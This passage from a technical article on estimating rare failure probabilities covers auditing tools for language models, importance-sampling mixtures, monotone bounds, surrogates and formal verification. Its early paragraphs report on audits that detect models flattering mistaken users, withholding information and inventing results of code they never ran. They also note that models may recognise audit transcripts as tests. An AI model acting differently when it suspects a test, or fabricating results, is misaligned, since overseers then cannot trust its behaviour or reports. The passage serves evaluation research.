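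Overall detection rates are a poor guide to this choice. Petri, one of Sheshadri and colleagues' tools, holds long test conversations with a model. An agent that could read summaries of these conversations had a slightly lower detection rate than an agent with chat alone, at 30.9% against 35.5%. But it identified models that give in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the chat agent. On models that withhold information to protect animals, the chat agent did better, with 60 against 37. A tester who already uses chat would therefore gain more from Petri than the overall rates suggest.

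The same experiment shows why the searches should stay separate. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as agents that didn't, and half of the agents that read them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Their findings were therefore not independent of Petri's, so any overlap between the two would mean little.

A search method that doesn't guess prompts differs even more. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and measure how quickly it learns. Their test prompts gave no sign that one Qwen model invents the results of code it never ran, although a very large prompt search by other researchers had found prompts that make it do so. With 5% of the trainable parameters,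 the model reached 64% of the score that full training gave, compared with 0% for two behaviours that the prompt search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The method doesn't need the triggering prompt, but someone still has to think of the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

Making the second search more like real use can also help. Anthropic gave an auditing agent real system prompts, tools and codebases, then had a judge compare an audit transcript with a genuine one and choose the more realistic. The judge picked the audit 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. It would pick the audit 50% of the time if the two were indistinguishable, so a model could probably still recognise many of the audits, but fewer than before.

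### Failures first reported from use

Users search for failures without planning to, and their inputs come from the operating distribution. A failure they report first is a good test of the search that missed it. The tester can begin by running the reported input through the search's own harness and judge. If the harness can't accept the input, the search excluded the failure. If the system fails but the judge passes the result, the judge needs fixing, as with GPT-4o's flattery. If the failure is caught, as it was when two of the libwebp harnesses ran the known bad file, the search could have found it but never produced the input.

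One way to estimate a search's detection rate from user-reported failures is to run the current search on an old release, where all those failures are still present, and count how many it finds. If it finds 8 of 20, the 95% interval for its detection rate is about 19% to 64%. The reported inputs have to stay out of the search's seeds and training data, or it will find the failures because it was given the inputs that trigger them. Comparing the reports with what the search found before release is a less fair test, because developers normally fix those failures before users can encounter them. Users can then report only what the search missed, so the overlap is zero whether it found 5% of the failures or 95%.

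New reports keep such a test up to date. When Hazimeh and colleagues updated the Magma benchmark in 2025, 57 of its 138 older bugs no longer fitted the changed code, but they found 246 new public vulnerability reports for its programs. Some of those reports did not come from people using the programs, and including bugs that other fuzzers found would bring back the bias in the JSON example.

Reports from ordinary users favour failures that happen often, which suits a tester who wants to know about $p$. They also favour failures that people notice and choose to report. A user who enjoys being flattered may never complain, and an attacker who finds a way in has reason to keep it secret.

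## Bounds that cover regions never visited

Planted failures, second searches and user reports all rely on failures that somebody already knows about, so none of them puts an upper bound on the probability of a different kind of failure. Engineers can get such a bound in several ways, which require extra test runs, assumptions about the system or more computing time.

### Keeping a share of ordinary draws

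The simplest protection is to take a fixed share $a$ of the draws from the operating distribution $f$ and only the rest from the steered sampler. For the cladding panel, with the steered part centred on 4, the proposal becomes

$$q(x) = a\,f(x) + (1-a)\,g(x)$$

where $g$ is the density of $N(4,1)$. Since $q(x)$ is never less than $a f(x)$, the weight $f(x)/q(x)$ is never more than $1/a$. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, calls this a defensive mixture and generally uses shares between 0.1 and 0.5.

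With $a = 0.1$, a suction failure gets a weight of 10 instead of 490 million. A run of 10,000 draws contains 1,000 ordinary ones, and suction breaks the panel in 1.35 of those on average. In 35% of runs, it breaks the panel exactly once. That failure adds 10/10,000 to the estimate, which increases from 0.000032 to about 0.001, and the relative error rises from 2.3% to 97%. The estimate is still 25% too low, but the relative error now shows that it is imprecise.

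In 26% of runs no suction failure appears, and the estimate is as wrong as it was without the mixture. The engineer now has a limit to report beside it, though. If real inputs fall in some region with probability $P$, each draw from the mixture falls there with probability at least $aP$. By the rule of three, when none of the $n$ draws is a suction failure,

$$P \le \frac{3}{an} = \frac{3}{0.1 \times 10{,}000} = 0.003$$

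at 95% confidence. The true probability of a suction failure is 0.00135. The engineer needs no idea of what the unseen failures look like, because the same limit holds for everything except the inward failures.

The table shows what different shares do in a run of 10,000 draws.

| Share of ordinary draws | Suction failures on average | Chance of seeing none | 95% limit if none appears | Relative error for inward failures alone |
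|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% | None | 2.1% |
| 10% | 1.35 | 26% | 0.003 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 6.7 | 0.1% | 0.0006 | 3.2% |
| 100% | 13.5 | 0.0001% | 0.0003 | 178% |

Half the draws give a lot of protection here, with little loss of precision. Hesterberg found a similar loss when he estimated a 1% tail probability with a sampler that was already well placed. Mixing in 10% ordinary draws raised the squared error by about a tenth, and mixing in 50% nearly doubled it.

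The limit is no lower than plain Monte Carlo would give with $an$ draws, however good the steered sampler is. With $a = 0.1$, it is about 95 times the estimate. To show that all other failures together have a probability below one in a million, the engineer would need 3 million ordinary draws, the kind of sample size that importance sampling was meant to avoid.

Hesterberg developed the method for a model of an electric utility's oil stocks, which could run out after one bad winter month or several poor ones together. A sampler shifted towards a single combination of months had unlimited weights even inside the shortage region, and he warned that this might never show up in the observed weights. With half the draws from the operating distribution and half from one shifted distribution, the estimate of the shortage probability was about 12 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo. Using a separate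 shifted distribution for each combination of months raised this to 55 times, so finding the design points is still worthwhile even with the ordinary draws as a safeguard.

*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) gives a stronger guarantee for mixtures with many parts. Each part's density is known and integrates to 1, so a regression can correct for parts that a run happened to sample too often or too rarely. The variance is then no higher than if the engineer had used only the draws from the best part. But the parts typically represent known failure mechanisms. For the panel mixture, the best part is the operating distribution, so the guarantee adds almost nothing.

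Capped weights also allow confidence bounds that hold at any sample size. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a defensive mixture to get them. Such bounds can be very loose. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the cap on the weights, would add 0.12 to the panel's estimate, so counting the ordinary draws works much better in that case. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) keeps each part of a learned proposal wide enough to avoid infinite variance, while leaving every part free to move towards the failures. But finite variance doesn't ensure that a proposal covers all the failures. The panel's original proposal, $N(4,1)$, already had finite variance and still missed 98% of $p$.

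Red teams can use the limit too, because it requires only a count of ordinary draws. If the developer of the chat assistant replaced 10,000 of the 100,000 post-retraining attacks with replayed conversations, about five of those conversations would be mixed-alphabet failures. The chance of seeing none would fall to 0.7%, provided the judge recognised such failures.

### Treating every unproved input as a failure

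An engineer who can assume something about the shape of the failure region may get a tighter limit from far fewer tests. Arief and colleagues assume that the region is orthogonally monotone, meaning that if an input breaks the system, so does every input at least as extreme in all coordinates. So if an input passes, every milder input passes too.

On the panel, all the passing draws from the run centred on 4 are inward pressures. The engineer has tested no suction, so under this rule all suction counts as failing, and the upper bound on $p$ is 0.5, which is valid but useless. If the engineer then tests a single suction of 2.9 and the panel holds, every weaker suction must be safe, and the upper bound drops to 0.0019, compared with a true $p$ of 0.00138. A failing test at 3.1 gives a lower bound of 0.001 in the same way, so two well-placed tests bound $p$ more tightly than a thousand random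 ones.

The bound depends on the assumption. If the clips also let go at suctions between 2 and 2.5, like the failure the engineer planted earlier, $p$ would be 0.018. The test at 2.9 would still pass, and the engineer would report an upper bound more than nine times too low.

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE (Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation), applies this reasoning to systems with many inputs. The first stage learns a set that contains every failure, and the second estimates that set's probability:

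1. Collect passing and failing inputs with any sampler, such as the cross-entropy method.
2. Draw a box from the origin, the mildest input, to each passing input. Everything inside a box is safe, and everything outside all the boxes counts as failing.
3. Train a small neural network to separate passing from failing inputs. Shift its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes.
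4. Find all the dominating points of the set that the network classifies as failing, and centre a mixture proposal on them.
5. Estimate the probability of that set by importance sampling.

The network loosens the bound slightly, but without it the boxes would have a jagged edge with far too many dominating points. Step 4 is possible because the network's equations are known, even if the system's aren't. Step 5 checks each draw against the network, so it needs no further runs of the system.

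The resulting certificate is one-sided. For a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ and risk $\delta$, it guarantees

$$P\big(\hat p < (1-\varepsilon)\,p\big) \le \delta$$

with a number of draws that grows only as a power of $\log(1/p)$. The estimate may be too high by any amount. A procedure that always returned 1 would satisfy the inequality, so Arief and colleagues have to show separately that their bounds are close enough to be useful.

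They tested this on problems with known answers. In one problem with two dominating points, a cross-entropy sampler with a single peak found only one point and gave about half the true probability, though its estimated relative error was mostly below 5%. Deep-PrAE's upper bound still held when they gave it the same sampler's draws. For a ten-step random walk, the upper bounds were at most 2.5 times too high.

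### The driving experiment

Arief and colleagues also applied Deep-PrAE to a simulated self-driving car that follows a human driver for 60 seconds. The human's acceleration changes at random every four seconds, which gives 15 normally distributed inputs. The car uses a standard set of equations to keep its distance, and a crash occurs when the gap falls below zero. They control how rare crashes are by changing how hard the car can brake.

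Nobody knows the true crash probability. Plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes in 10,000 runs at any setting. A single-peaked cross-entropy sampler and multilevel splitting both gave stable estimates. Arief and colleagues conclude that these were too low, because two other methods without certificates gave higher ones. At one setting, the boxes alone had 5,644 dominating points, while the network had 42. The researchers calculate that checking whether the crash rate at this setting is below one in 100 million would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo.

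That comparison is fair only if crashes are monotone in the inputs. The evidence for this is a set of plots of crashing and non-crashing inputs. They show the first five of the 15 coordinates, two at a time, with the others held constant. The plots look monotone, but they come from random samples and could easily miss a narrow exception. Arief and colleagues describe the driving task only as close to monotone, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. A later paper on self-driving cars, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), attaches the same condition to the guarantee.

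The bound also gets looser as the number of inputs grows. Suppose there are 15 independent, normally distributed inputs, and a test passes with each one two standard deviations from its mean. The box that the test proves safe contains only half the probability, compared with 95% for a single input.

### When a surrogate fills the gaps

Many engineers replace a slow system with a surrogate, a fast statistical model fitted to the tests so far, and compute the failure probability from its predictions. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process, which predicts a value for each untested input from nearby results and gives the uncertainty of that prediction. The predictions range from 0 (safe) to 1 (failing). If the system always responds to an input in the same way, the final estimate counts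 any input with a prediction below 0.5 as safe.

Deep-PrAE treats an untested region in the opposite way. Suppose the strongest suction tested on the panel is 2, and the panel passes. At stronger suction, the Gaussian process's prediction moves back towards 0.5, its value in the absence of data, but with the settings that Moss and colleagues use it never reaches 0.5, so all stronger suction counts as safe, however far it is from any test. Under the monotone rule, it would all count as failing, and the upper bound would be 0.023.

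Moss and colleagues guard against this by choosing some new tests where the surrogate is most uncertain. The rest go to the predicted edge of the failure region and to its interior. On a problem with two separate square failure regions and a budget of 90 tests, the full strategy had a relative error of 4%. Testing only the uncertain places did almost as well, also with an error of 4%, while testing only the predicted edge gave an error of 94%.

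Moss and colleagues then estimated how often a neural network fails to detect a runway in simulated camera images. After 999 tests, 571 of them failures, they estimated the failure probability at 0.0058. Plain Monte Carlo would have found about six failures in the same number of tests. They varied only two inputs, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and left weather, time of day and other airports to future work. With 999 tests, it is possible to cover a two-dimensional space quite densely, but not a space with dozens of inputs.

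A more cautious engineer could count an input as failing unless the surrogate predicts with high confidence that it is safe. This would raise the estimate in untested regions. But that confidence would still depend on an assumption about how quickly the system's behaviour can change from one input to the next, and inputs like the panel's silent clips violate that assumption.

### Proving that no design point is missing

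When engineers can write the failure condition as an equation, they can sometimes search all inputs at once. *Failure domain analysis using Sliced-Normal distributions* (Hammond, Crespo and Montomoli, 2023) does this for failure regions defined by polynomials. The method relies on the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. For example, $x^2 - 2x + 2$ equals $(x-1)^2 + 1$, so it is at least 1 for every $x$, including values nobody has tried.

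In their setting, an input becomes less probable as a certain polynomial $\varphi$ rises. The optimiser looks for the largest $\gamma$ for which it can prove $\varphi \ge \gamma$ over the whole failure region, by writing $\varphi - \gamma$ in terms of sums of squares. This proves that no failing input is more probable than the best one found, which is therefore the first design point. The algorithm then treats a small sphere around that point as safe and searches again. If the next answer lies on the sphere's surface, it enlarges the sphere and searches again. It stops when a new design point is less than 1% as likely as the first.

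For the panel, the two conditions are $x - 4 \ge 0$ and $-x - 3 \ge 0$. The algorithm handles each condition separately, and it would find both design points even if the clips give no warning. A design point at 4 is 3% as likely as one at −3, so the cut-off does not exclude it.

The guarantee has gaps. It covers only a chosen range of inputs. A sphere that starts too large or grows too fast can enclose a neighbouring design point. One design point below the 1% cut-off usually matters little, but several hundred could together outweigh the first. If the failure condition isn't a polynomial, Hammond and colleagues use an ordinary gradient search instead, which can miss design points.

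Their examples are small. With two inputs, the search took four seconds on a laptop and found five design points, and the ordinary and provable versions of the search agreed. With seven inputs and 15 failure conditions, it took 170 seconds. They checked this result by seeing that sampled failures clustered around the design points, which is weaker evidence than a proof. The algebra also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A general fourth-degree polynomial has 330 coefficients with seven inputs and 4.6 million with 100.

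### Formal verification

Formal verification extends the same idea from design points to whole systems. A verifier translates a program into logical formulas and checks whether any input can violate a stated property. If it proves that none can, the probability of violating that property is zero under every operating distribution.

A verifier would easily find the web server's padding fault, which the fuzzer missed, by checking whether the divisor can be zero. Solving one equation gives the padding that crashes the server. The formulas for a large program are much harder to solve, and the proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. For example, a proof that curl never writes outside its memory would not rule out the cookie flaw.

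Verifiers can treat some neural networks in the same way. Many networks are built from units that compute $y = \max(x, 0)$. Arief and colleagues express each unit with a variable $z$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$y \ge x, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le x + M(1-z), \qquad y \le Mz$$

These constraints force $y = x$ when $z = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $z = 0$. $M$ is larger than any value the engineer expects, so the proof does not cover inputs that exceed $M$. Deep-PrAE uses this encoding to find the dominating points of its own small network.

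The number of these variables grows in proportion to the number of units, but in the worst case a solver has to consider every combination of zeros and ones. Twenty units have about a million combinations, and 300 have about $10^{90}$. Good solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but the search of the small digit reader still hadn't finished after a week. Moss and colleagues wrote in 2023 that verifying large networks remained a challenge. Language models present a further obstacle because nobody can write "dangerous advice" as a set of inequalities.

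If a verifier can prove only some inputs safe, $p$ still can't exceed the total probability of the remaining inputs, and engineers can focus their tests on those.

### What to report beside a tiny probability

Each of these bounds depends on information that the estimate and its error bar leave out, so anyone who publishes a tiny failure probability should state at least four more things. The table gives them for a panel run with 10% ordinary draws and no suction failure.

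| Item | Panel run |
|---|---|
| Input distribution | Wind pressure follows $N(0,1)$, in standard deviations from the average |
| Excluded inputs | Everything except steady pressure, such as flying debris or corroded clips |
| Draws from the operating distribution | 1,000 of 10,000, with no failures |
| Upper bound beside the estimate | Estimate 0.000032; upper limit 0.003 at 95% confidence |

The choice of input distribution can change the estimate as much as the system itself does. Moss and colleagues stress that their runway figure depends largely on the distribution they chose for the approach. The list of excluded inputs can never be complete, but writing it makes people look at what the simulator, harness or prompt generator cannot produce. CrowdStrike's list would have included every update with a real pattern in field 21.

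The third item should include only independent draws. If the upper bound comes from an assumption such as monotonicity rather than ordinary draws, the report should name the assumption and the evidence for it. If one of the 1,000 ordinary draws had failed, the 95% limit would be 0.0047, and the engineer should publish the failing input with it.
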